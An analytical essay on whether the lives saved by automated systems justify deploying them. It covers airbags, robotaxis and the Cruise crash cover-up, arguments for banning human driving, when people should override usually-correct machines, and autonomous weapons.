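NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) estimates that airbags had saved 28,244 lives by the start of 2009. By then investigators had confirmed that airbags had killed 296 people: 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Airbags saved about 95 people for each one they killed, but the ratio was about 230 to one for driver airbags and only about 26 to one for passenger airbags. Passenger airbags had an even worse record early on. In November 1996, NHTSA estimated that they had saved 164 people and knew of 31 crashes in which one had killed a child.

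The first passenger airbags did children more harm than good. Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, studied deaths in frontal crashes in seats that had these airbags. Of the 351 children aged 12 or under who died, 146 were killed by the airbag in a crash they would otherwise have survived, including 27 of the 42 babies under one. Among drivers with first-generation airbags, the share of deaths caused this way was less than 3 in 1,000. Airbags saved lives overall, so looking only at the total would have hidden the harm to children.

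NHTSA kept airbags in cars and tried to stop them killing children. It had warned parents about rear-facing child seats in 1991, and from late 1995 campaigned for children to ride in the back. It required clearer warning labels and let some owners install a switch to turn the airbag off. In March 1997 it also allowed carmakers to use a gentler crash test, and they quickly fitted less forceful airbags to their 1998 and 1999 models. Over the same calendar years, cars certified under the new test had 83 percent fewer child deaths from airbags per registered vehicle than cars with first-generation airbags. NHTSA had expected a cut of 44 percent and feared that more unbelted adults might die, but Kahane found no significant change in the risk to adults.

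Public behaviour changed as well. In 1996, 78 percent of parents thought young children could safely ride in front of an airbag, but by 2002 only 18 percent did, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*. Newer airbags, which can deploy more gently or not at all when a child is in the seat, began to reach the market in 2003. By the end of 2008, investigators had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in cars of model year 2004 or later.

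Waiting for those newer designs would have been a serious mistake. Kahane estimates that airbags had saved 16,905 adults and teenagers by the end of 2004, nearly all with older designs. But gentler airbags were also an option. Carmakers already had the technology for them when NHTSA changed the test, and researchers had written about the danger to children since the 1970s. NHTSA and the carmakers were right to deploy airbags, but they are still answerable for taking so long to make them less forceful.

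### Drivers who are already careful

Driverless cars could similarly reduce crashes overall while putting careful drivers at greater risk. Suppose 10 percent of drivers are reckless and cause 55 crashes per million miles, while the rest are careful and cause five, for an average of ten. A driverless car that causes eight is 20 percent safer than the average driver but 60 percent more dangerous than a careful one. Crashes fall by 20 percent if everyone switches to it, but rise by 27 percent if only the careful drivers do.

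Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to other people's ends. A philosopher in his tradition could object to promoting self-driving cars even if everyone switches to them, because a careful driver would give up some of the safety of their own driving for the benefit of others, and might well refuse if someone explained the figures. On this view, governments should not promote the cars until they are safer than most drivers, and perhaps not until they are safer than the best.

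A utilitarian, who judges policies by their total effect on everyone's welfare, would reply that every transport policy puts somebody at risk, and that holding the cars back until they are safer than the best drivers would let many people die to protect a smaller number. For public policy this reply is mostly right, as long as reckless drivers switch to the cars. Careful drivers would then benefit too, because a reckless driver can hit anyone. Engineers who can build a car that is safer than the average driver will probably soon build one that is safer than the best driver.

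The objection is strongest against cars that are only slightly safer than the average driver, such as those RAND's 10 percent policy would allow. It hardly applies to Waymo, whose 82 percent reduction would give the machine in this example 1.8 crashes per million miles, far below the careful drivers' five.

### The Cruise crash

Counting lives can settle whether to deploy a machine, but the count depends on what its maker reveals. On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped on top of her, and then drove on with her underneath.

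Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the crash from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned. The car had tracked the woman as she walked across its lane, and had sped up because its software predicted that she would clear the lane in time. When the Nissan threw her back into that lane, the car could still have avoided her by braking at once. It braked too late and hit her at almost 19 miles an hour. The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged her about 20 feet, although one of its cameras had her legs in view, and stopped only because her body was making a wheel spin. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), she survived with severe injuries.

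Koopman argues that the car should have waited for a remote worker's approval before moving. He suspects that Cruise's designers were reacting to criticism of robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic, in which case their solution created a danger worse than the blocked traffic.

The next day, Cruise briefed regulators and journalists. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging. The company showed journalists a video that ended at the moment of impact. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a video call in which employees tried to show NHTSA the full recording, but the part with the dragging failed to play and nobody described it. Cruise did send NHTSA the full video that day, but it left the dragging out of the written reports it filed that afternoon and eight days later. According to NHTSA's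 *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a written report on 3 November.

Cruise kept its cars on the road in the meantime. Koopman reports that Cruise's chief executive defended this by calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the company's overall safety record. This was a bad use of the cost-of-delay argument, because even if Cruise's cars had been safer than human drivers on average, that would not have justified leaving a known fault in all of them. Cruise eventually recalled 950 vehicles.

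On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*). KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* cites safety concerns and the company's failure to disclose the full details of the crash. Cruise then halted its driverless cars nationwide. The chief executive resigned, others who had dealt with regulators left, and the company cut 24 percent of its staff.

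In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and to report its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. In November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. Its driverless taxi service never resumed, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis that December.

The fines came to $2 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits did far more damage, and Koopman thinks the company's silence about the dragging was arguably the main reason it had to shut down. Concealing a crash can therefore harm a company more than the crash itself, but only if regulators are willing to suspend a permit.

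### Trustworthiness as evidence

In written answers to senators, Smith argued more broadly from such cases that the best proxy for the safety of an automated driving system is the trustworthiness of the company behind it. Regulators have to decide before the cars have driven far enough to prove they are safe. The company decides when the software is ready, how closely to watch it and what to tell the public when it fails. If the company is careless or dishonest about those things, regulators have reason to doubt the safety of its cars too.

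By Smith's test, a trustworthy company explains its approach to safety, makes a promise to the public and keeps that promise. Smith (2019) describes the promise as one to manage public expectations, supervise the product for its whole life, and repair harm "promptly, fully, and publicly".

The record since then both weakens and supports his argument. Stanford CIS's *How Self-Driving Car Makers Measure Their Own Progress* reports his earlier view that no company was likely to drive far enough to prove statistically that its cars matched human drivers. Waymo has now done so for injuries, and on the streets where it has driven most, its crash record is better evidence than anyone's opinion of the company's character. Trust in the company still matters because it supplies much of that record, and because the record includes little data on deaths, snow, new software and failures that affect a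 whole fleet.

Cruise and Waymo fit Smith's claim. Cruise misled regulators, and its cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's did. But two companies are very little evidence, and a candid company can still build an unsafe car. Officials may also mistake good public relations for honesty. They would do better to look at conduct they can check, such as whether a company reports failures before anyone asks and whether its first account of a crash proves accurate.

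Smith's assessment of Waymo is mixed. He credits the company for publicly explaining what went wrong in the San Francisco blackout. But after the Cruise crash, he assumed every company would make its cars able to detect someone underneath them. Waymo's cars have since killed a cat and then a dog in circumstances that made him think he was wrong, and he warned that the next victim could be a child.

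Courts can also bring out facts that companies keep to themselves. Smith describes a 2019 crash in which a driver relying on Tesla's driver-assistance system ran a stop sign, killing one person and seriously injuring another. For years Tesla insisted that it did not have key data about the crash, but after an independent expert recovered the data from a computer in the car, Tesla acknowledged that it had a copy on its servers. The jury's verdict included $200 million in punitive damages, which a judge upheld in February 2026. The victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers. Tesla's contracts would have sent customers to private arbitration, and other drivers might never have heard about the missing data.

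### How much delay accountability can justify

Holding companies accountable can save lives, because it gives them a reason to prevent harm and reveals faults they might otherwise hide. It also matters for its own sake. A woman dragged along a street by a robotaxi deserves compensation and the truth about what happened, even if neither prevents another crash. But people can die while a regulator sets up reporting rules.

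The number of deaths caused by a delay depends on the size of the fleet. Waymo drives a little over 200 million miles a year. If human drivers have 10 deaths per billion miles and machines have two, as in the earlier example, a fleet of that size saves fewer than two lives a year, and a three-month delay means about 0.4 more deaths. The delay is worth it if the new rules have even a 4 percent chance of preventing a fault that would kill ten people. If machines that were 90 percent safer drove 80 percent of American miles, the same delay would mean about 6,600 more deaths, and hardly any reporting rule could justify that. Governments should therefore settle their demands for data, insurance and access to the courts while fleets are small.

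A company must also be able to meet those demands. Publishing mileage, keeping crash recordings and telling a regulator that a car dragged someone take days or weeks. If a company refuses, the company, not the regulator, is answerable for the lives lost while it holds out. A regulator loses that defence if it keeps adding conditions or will not say what would satisfy it. The regulator also does not need to wait for lawyers to settle every question about liability. It can require the company to accept responsibility for its cars' crashes as a condition of the permit, and leave the harder cases for the courts to work out later.

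Smith gives another reason to tolerate some delay. He compares a city's power to restrict the cars to a boiler valve that releases pressure before an explosion. A local refusal may lead to a few deaths but make a national backlash less likely. On RAND's figures, though, only a likely and very long backlash would outweigh decades of benefit, so Smith's argument can excuse restrictions in a few cities but not a national ban.

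Suspending a service that already works is harder to justify than delaying a new one. Suspending Cruise probably caused few or no deaths, because nobody had shown that its cars were safer than human drivers. If California and other states suspended Waymo for three months and its passengers went back to average human drivers, there would be about 160 more injury crashes, according to Waymo's figures. That is a strong reason to punish ordinary misconduct with fines or a freeze on growth instead of a suspension. But if the misconduct were falsifying crash reports, regulators could no longer rely on that estimate. They would be justified in stopping the cars until they had checked the company's records, and the company would be answerable for the injuries in the meantime.

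## Overriding a machine that is usually right

When a state suspends a safe robotaxi service, passengers go back to human drivers and some of them get hurt. Someone who switches off an automated car and takes the wheel does the same thing on a smaller scale. If the state is responsible for the extra injuries, the driver presumably is too. Several philosophers have used this cost-of-delay reasoning to conclude that governments should eventually stop people from driving. But people mostly overrule machines when something looks wrong, and a machine's average record is weak evidence of how it performs at those moments, so a better record than a person's own doesn't show that the person should never overrule it.

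### Human drivers as drunk robots

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in 2017 that it is wrong to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars are safer for other people. A human driver would then be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". Bhargava and Berkey quote this phrase and try to justify it in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. The argument concerns third parties, because people have a much weaker right to risk a stranger's life than their own. Sparrow and Howard expected lawsuits to push the law in this direction, because a pedestrian could sue if hit by a driver who had just switched off a safer system.

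Justia's *Should Self-Driving Cars Be Mandatory?* (2016) also supported a ban on human driving, calling the argument "really quite simple" because a ban would save many lives. Müller and Gogoll's *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (2020) favoured banning human drivers from regular traffic once machines are significantly safer, but looked for a way to accommodate people who love driving.

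Bhargava and Berkey give the most careful version of the argument. They assume that automated cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, work as well for getting around and put other people at less risk. They then appeal to the principle that if two ways of doing something are equally available, effective and affordable, and one is significantly more dangerous to others, people must use the safer one. On this principle, drunk driving is wrong because the driver could have got home another way, perhaps with some inconvenience, and chose to endanger people instead. Someone who drives when an automated car would do makes the same choice, and usually avoids even less inconvenience.

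Bhargava and Berkey compare a ban on selling new human-driven cars to compulsory vaccination. Each vaccinated person protects others, and the protection grows as more people are vaccinated. They cite an estimate that automated cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10 percent of vehicles, but 21,700 if they made up 90 percent, so nine times as many cars would save about 20 times as many lives. They think a ban would be easier to justify than a vaccine mandate, because it involves no injection and exposes nobody to a new kind of risk. They would still let people drive the cars they already own for some years, since many could not afford to replace them.

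The vaccination comparison is weaker than it was. The estimate assumes that much of the benefit comes from automated cars coordinating with one another. But Waymo's cars have had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on streets where nearly all the other drivers were human, so most of that reduction did not depend on other people switching to automated cars.

A libertarian could reject the whole argument by appealing to John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. On a common reading, "harm" means violating somebody's rights, and small risks do not violate rights. Jogging on the pavement instead of a treadmill might knock someone over, but nobody would ban it. Someone who goes for a drive purely for fun could have stayed at home, so they impose the whole risk of that drive on others. Driving to work instead of taking an automated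 car adds less risk, because the automated car would have imposed some risk too. The libertarian concludes that if the law allows the pleasure drive, it should allow the commute.

Bhargava and Berkey accept the comparison but conclude instead that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often already wrong. Most people would find that hard to believe, but the libertarian has a problem too. At one death per 90 million miles, a ten-mile drive has about a 1 in 9 million chance of killing someone. Choosing to drive instead of using a machine that is 80 percent safer adds a risk of about 1 in 11 million. A drunk driver who was ten times as dangerous as average would still have only a 1 in 900,000 chance of killing someone on the same trip. If tiny risks are always permissible, then that drunk driver's trip is permissible too. Governments forbid drunk driving because the risk adds up over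 millions of trips, and if machines could do all of America's driving with 80 percent fewer deaths, human driving would add up to about 29,000 extra deaths a year.

The argument for a ban is therefore fairly good if its assumptions hold, but they do not hold yet. Bhargava and Berkey assume cars that can drive anywhere, but Waymo serves a limited number of cities. They also count even a 5 or 10 percent difference in risk as significant. Confirming a difference that small in deaths would take tens of billions of miles of driving. A machine only that much safer than the average driver would also put many careful drivers at greater risk, so a ban would need a much larger margin.

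Bhargava and Berkey want carmakers to leave out a manual mode that people could use for fun, but carmakers could do that and still keep an emergency control. A person who drives manually every day replaces the machine for whole trips, while a passenger who hits the brake because the car has not reacted to a child replaces it for only two seconds.

### When overriding pays

Suppose that people override a machine in some set of cases. Let q be the share of those cases in which the machine was wrong and the person was right. Let G be the average number of lives that each of these correct overrides saves, and L the average number lost in each of the others. Overriding saves lives overall when:

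qG > (1 − q)L

q > L / (G + L)

This formula does not include the machine's overall accuracy. Suppose a car makes 10,000 difficult decisions and gets 9,900 right. An attentive safety driver corrects 60 of the 100 errors and wrongly interferes with 40 good decisions. Then q is 60 percent, and the two together get 9,920 right, even if the driver alone would have got only 9,700 right. A more nervous driver who corrects the same 60 errors but wrongly interferes with 240 good decisions has a q of 20 percent and lowers the total to 9,720.

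If the number of lives saved by a correct override (G) equals the number lost to a mistaken one (L), the threshold is 50 percent, so people should override only when they are more likely to be right than the machine. But if a correct override averts a disaster 100 times as large as the harm from a mistaken one, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent. In 1,000 overrides, 20 correct ones that each save 100 people would save 2,000 lives, which outweighs the 980 lost if each of the other overrides kills one person.

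A machine's accuracy matters indirectly, because an accurate machine gives people fewer errors to find. Let e be the share of its decisions that are wrong, h the share of those errors that people correct, and f the share of its right decisions that they spoil. Then:

q = eh / (eh + (1 − e)f)

Overriding improves results only if people are more likely to overrule the machine when it is wrong than when it is right. This table shows how many times more likely they must be.

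| Machine's error rate | Equal stakes | Correct override saves 100 times what a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times | 0.09 times |
| 1% | 99 times | 0.99 times |
| 0.1% | 999 times | 10 times |

People who defend obeying good machines are right that when a needless override does as much harm as a missed error, each tenfold improvement in the machine makes it about ten times harder for a human to override it usefully. But when a missed error does far more harm, even someone who overrode the machine at random could do some good, provided the machine was wrong often enough.

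The right-hand column is easy to abuse. Anyone who dislikes a machine's decision can imagine a catastrophe it might cause and claim the 1 percent threshold. But an override can cause a catastrophe too, and then L is just as large as G. A person who relies on the low threshold needs a reason to think that, in the cases at hand, the machine's mistakes are much worse than their own.

### Overrides in the air

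Aviation has decades of experience with people overriding machines that are usually right, and the results seem to conflict. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, most of them children, was on course to hit a DHL cargo jet with two pilots over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft with TCAS get too close, their computers exchange signals so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

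An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two desks, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the plane's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed them to climb, while the cargo jet's TCAS instructed its pilots to descend. The cargo pilots followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

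The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. A pilot who goes against TCAS in this way moves in the direction TCAS has just assigned to the other aircraft, so the override will nearly always be wrong if the other crew obeys. Because the stakes are equal, with planeloads of people on both sides, an override needs a q of 50 percent, and here q is close to zero.

The crew had some reason to follow the controller over TCAS. Their manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, and German investigators found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. A Swiss court later convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide. Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, but they keep a narrow right to override it when obeying would endanger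 the aircraft, for example by flying it into a mountain.

The lesson of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes is nearly the opposite. The aircraft had software called MCAS that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to losing lift. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off MCAS repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who could not hold the nose up. The plane crashed, killing 189 people.

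A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the motor MCAS was using and landed safely. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew also cut the power, but they were flying too fast to turn the backup wheel by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

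Modern airliners are extremely safe, and much of that safety comes from automation. But this didn't help the pilots once the sensor had failed, because MCAS was then wrong every time and q was close to 100 percent. Boeing has since made the software compare two sensors and act only once each time they detect a problem. It also limited MCAS so that pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the control column.

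A third system avoids most of the conflict between pilot and machine. Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with software that compares the jet's path with a map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the software rolls it upright and pulls up. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 went into a dive. The software levelled it out, and he woke up in time to take over. By the early 2020s the Air Force had credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

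Pilots can override the software that steers a jet away from the ground. Its engineers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid the ground. The software therefore waits until almost the last moment, later than a competent pilot would normally pull up. By then nearly everyone would agree that the jet must climb. A pilot who has passed out needs the system most and cannot override it. The number of pilots saved does not measure how good the overrides are, because it leaves out the times when a pilot switched the system off or fought it.

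Accident reports have a similar gap. An override that goes badly wrong leads to an investigation, but a correct one may end in an ordinary landing that few people hear about. Lion Air's flight of 28 October became well known only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. Estimating q requires counting all the overrides, which is easier in experiments and courtrooms than in aviation.

### People who overrule stronger systems

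The best-known summary of the experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone but slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended on which was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

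Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from the same laboratory. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people on their own were right 55 percent of the time, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, and people with the AI's advice reached 69 percent. When identifying birds from photographs, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people on their own reached 81 percent, and 90 percent with the AI's advice. They suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at noticing when the AI is wrong. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or its level of confidence, made no significant difference.

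These results are evidence that q is often below 50 percent when the machine is stronger, but they do not show that the pattern is fixed. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss disappears when you count only the studies from 2022 and 2023. The AI systems in those experiments were also far weaker than today's, and using stronger ones could change the result in either direction. Better machines leave fewer errors to catch, but people may also learn to interfere less.

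A newer study, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), allows a direct estimate of q. It reanalysed more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies and detecting deepfake videos. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. It disagreed with the person and was right in about 21 percent of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13 percent. People gave way to correct advice only 34 percent of the time, but they rejected wrong advice 80 percent of the time.

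Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with judgments that people had made without AI help. The table gives the resulting values of q, calculated from their figures.

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct overrides, share of all cases | Mistaken overrides, share of all cases | q |
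|---|---|---|---|
| The person who disagreed with the AI | 10.4% | 13.9% | 43% |
| A second, independent person | 6.1% | 6.1% | 50% |

If every error matters equally, people who stuck to their own view did slightly more harm than good. The independent tie-breaker did better. The second procedure was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, and by 4.45 percentage points when Berger and colleagues pooled them.

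But the ranking depends on how the benefit of a correct override compares with the harm of a mistaken one. With a q of 43 percent, overriding helps on balance once the benefit is about a third larger than the harm. The tie-breaker makes fewer mistakes but also corrects fewer of the AI's errors, in 6.1 percent of cases compared with 10.4 percent when the first person decides. If the benefit is more than about 1.8 times the harm, letting the first person decide is better. A hospital that worries mainly about missed cancers should still prefer the tie-breaker, because it also caught a larger share of the true cases in all ten datasets.

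Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real bail decisions by judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime, and recommended release or detention before trial. The judges overrode 18 percent of its recommendations, including more than half of its recommendations to detain.

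Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so Angelova and colleagues estimated it from the behavior of similar defendants under more lenient judges. They could do this because the court assigned judges almost at random. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people. Overriding raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent could have done better by choosing at random.

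The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They had no more experience than the others but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges became harsher after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that the study covered only 62 judges, so the findings about the best ones come from about six people.

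A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a very different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on cash bail. When the judge did not see it, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in just over 30 percent of cases. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following the algorithm automatically would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have committed a new crime. These results are interim, but they are a reason not to assume that an algorithm makes better decisions than the person it advises.

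The two studies differ partly because they compare different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so a judge's leniency did not affect the comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the algorithm's actual recommendations, which were harsher. A recommendation to demand bail combines a prediction about the defendant with a view about how much risk the public should accept. More accurate predictions will not settle disagreements about that view, because a judge can agree with the prediction and still reject the recommendation. A general may likewise reject a machine's war plan because of its aims.

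In other recent experiments, people have improved on systems that outperform them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked the legal requirements for default judgments, which courts can grant when one side never responds. Reviewers without help did worse than the AI on every requirement. Reviewers with the AI's help generally did better than both the AI alone and the unaided reviewers, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

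*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people and AI systems answering quiz-style questions. People alone got slightly more than a third right. The teams got 81.7 percent right, compared with about 75 percent if they had always chosen the better of the two AI answers. They gave an answer that differed from both AIs only 7.7 percent of the time, and most of those overrides were probably correct, given how far the teams exceeded 75 percent.

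A weaker partner can help because people and machines make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which, for this reason, groups combining doctors and AI systems did better than groups of either alone. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that adding a human to a stronger AI has repeatedly made decisions worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration.

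### Designing the override

One way to raise q is to be selective about who may override. If a company recorded every override and how it turned out, it could give more freedom to employees who override well, as the best bail judges do, and less to the rest. It would need enough cases to tell skill from luck, and a way to work out what the machine would have done. For cars, that means simulating the moments after a driver intervened.

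A second doctor can look at a scan tomorrow, but there is no time for a second opinion in a car on a motorway. A passenger who has been reading may need from two seconds to more than half a minute to understand the traffic. If passengers could take the wheel at any moment, most of their interventions would probably be mistakes. People who rarely drive would also lose the skill to drive well.

A stop button is better than a steering wheel because a mistaken override does less harm. If a needless stop does a hundredth of the harm that a justified one prevents, stopping makes sense once the chance that it is needed exceeds about 1 percent, even if no enormous catastrophe is at stake. The button should bring the car to a gentle halt at the roadside, since stopping dead in a fast lane could kill someone. Firefighters need a separate control to move a stalled car out of the way, as they had to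 during San Francisco's blackout.

Employers and courts also affect how people use an override. Someone who wrongly overrules a machine is easy to blame, while someone who goes along with a faulty machine can say they followed the system. The fair test is whether the override was reasonable given what the person could see at the time. If a company punished every mistaken override, a safety driver who was right 60 percent of the time would be punished for four overrides in ten, and would soon stop overriding the car.

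## The argument applied to autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since the 1970s, warships have carried automatic guns of this kind, such as the American Phalanx, that can find and shoot at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could react. The dispute today is mostly about weapons that would choose human targets, or attack vehicles and buildings with civilians nearby. Supporters argue that these weapons could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, so a ban would lead to more deaths. This is the cost-of-delay argument, except that a state using the weapon does the killing itself, whereas a regulator who approves robotaxis only permits a risk.

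### The humanitarian case

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the fullest version of the case in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He concludes that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain", because soldiers in battle take revenge after heavy losses, follow unclear orders and panic.

Arkin's best reason for expecting robots to do better than soldiers is that robots do not have to protect themselves. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car coming too fast may have two seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb or a family. A robot can let the car come closer, because if there is a bomb, the army loses only a machine. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, combine information faster, feel no fear or anger, and report crimes by the soldiers working beside them.

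He thinks robots could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported it descending towards them, as an attacker would.

Arkin argues that if robots came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, there might be a moral imperative to use them. He points out that Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, has called for armies to use precision-guided bombs in cities. But he expected progress to come "not soon and not easily", and had tested his own prototype only in simulation. He opposes a permanent ban but accepts delay, because he does not claim that anyone has yet shown robots to be safer. Arkin (2015) supported a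 moratorium until researchers found out whether the benefits were real. After that, he would allow robots only on narrow missions, such as guarding a perimeter, and alongside soldiers.

Governments have been less cautious. In the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the United Nations weapons talks in Geneva, American officials compared the life-saving potential of these technologies to that of driverless cars. They listed five ways to protect civilians:

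- munitions that destroy or disarm themselves if they miss their target
- software that helps commanders notice civilians
- better predictions of what an attack will damage
- automatic identification, tracking and engagement of targets
- robots and defensive systems that give soldiers under fire more time to think

The paper contains good evidence that precision helps. American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years with hundreds of bombs, then destroyed it with a few laser-guided ones. But people chose that bridge as the target. Most of the officials' examples are of weapons that hit what a person selected, or of software that informs a person's decision. These examples support automation in war generally much better than they support weapons that decide whom to attack.

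Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, has made both a strong and a modest version of the argument. In Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’: Bob Work* (2019), he accused campaigners for a ban of being willing to sacrifice American troops and accept more civilian casualties "on the off chance" that a dangerous weapon will someday exist. This resembles Musk's charge against journalists. But Work also said that no fully unsupervised weapon existed and that the American military would not want one. He feared losing lives that targeting aids for analysts, artillery crews and pilots might save. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, replied that it wanted a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force. Such a treaty need not prohibit software that advises a person, so much of the disagreement was about the treaty's wording.

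By 2021 Work was vice-chairman of a government commission on AI. *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reports that he thought autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people, and called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". An imperative to test an idea is much easier to defend than one to deploy a weapon, and Arkin's moratorium would satisfy Work's imperative as long as research continued.

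### Whose lives count

When a robotaxi prevents a crash, everyone agrees that the person it saved counts. In war, people disagree about whose deaths to include. Suppose an army could carry out the same operation with soldiers or with robots, with these results:

| People killed | With soldiers | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| The army's own soldiers | 50 | 0 |
| Civilians | 100 | 130 |
| Enemy combatants | 400 | 500 |

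The robots save 50 lives if only the army's own soldiers are counted, and 20 if civilians are counted too. They cause 30 more deaths than they prevent if only civilians are counted, and 80 more if everyone is. Whether a politician is right to say that robots "save lives" therefore depends on whose lives are counted.

The case for counting harm to one's own soldiers includes more than their deaths. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that a state must use autonomous weapons once they obey the laws of war as well as human-operated systems such as drones do, because fewer of its people would then suffer psychological harm or carry guilt for killing. Compared with drones, though, autonomous weapons would save few soldiers' lives, because a drone pilot in Nevada is already safe from enemy fire.

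In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller give priority to the civilians of the country under attack. They call those civilians' risk of unjust death r₁ if the attacking force is entirely human and r₂ if it includes robots. They would permit the robots only if r₂ is lower than r₁ and as low as technology can make it. In their view, an army may not protect its own soldiers by shifting danger to foreign civilians, so they would forbid the robots in the table.

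Simpson and Müller borrow an example to explain why a lower death toll is not enough to justify a policy. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them will die on average. One policy halves everybody's risk and leads to 20 deaths. Another leads to only 11, but does so by raising a million people's risk fivefold. They reject the second policy because nobody could justify it to that million. Early airbags similarly reduced deaths overall but put children at greater risk. Robots that removed all the danger to soldiers and some of the danger to civilians would be acceptable, since nobody would be worse off.

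This calculation excludes enemy combatants because the law of war allows soldiers to kill them. Excluding them is a reasonable way to judge whether a weapon is lawful, but it makes "saving lives" a misleading description of a weapon that kills more conscripts.

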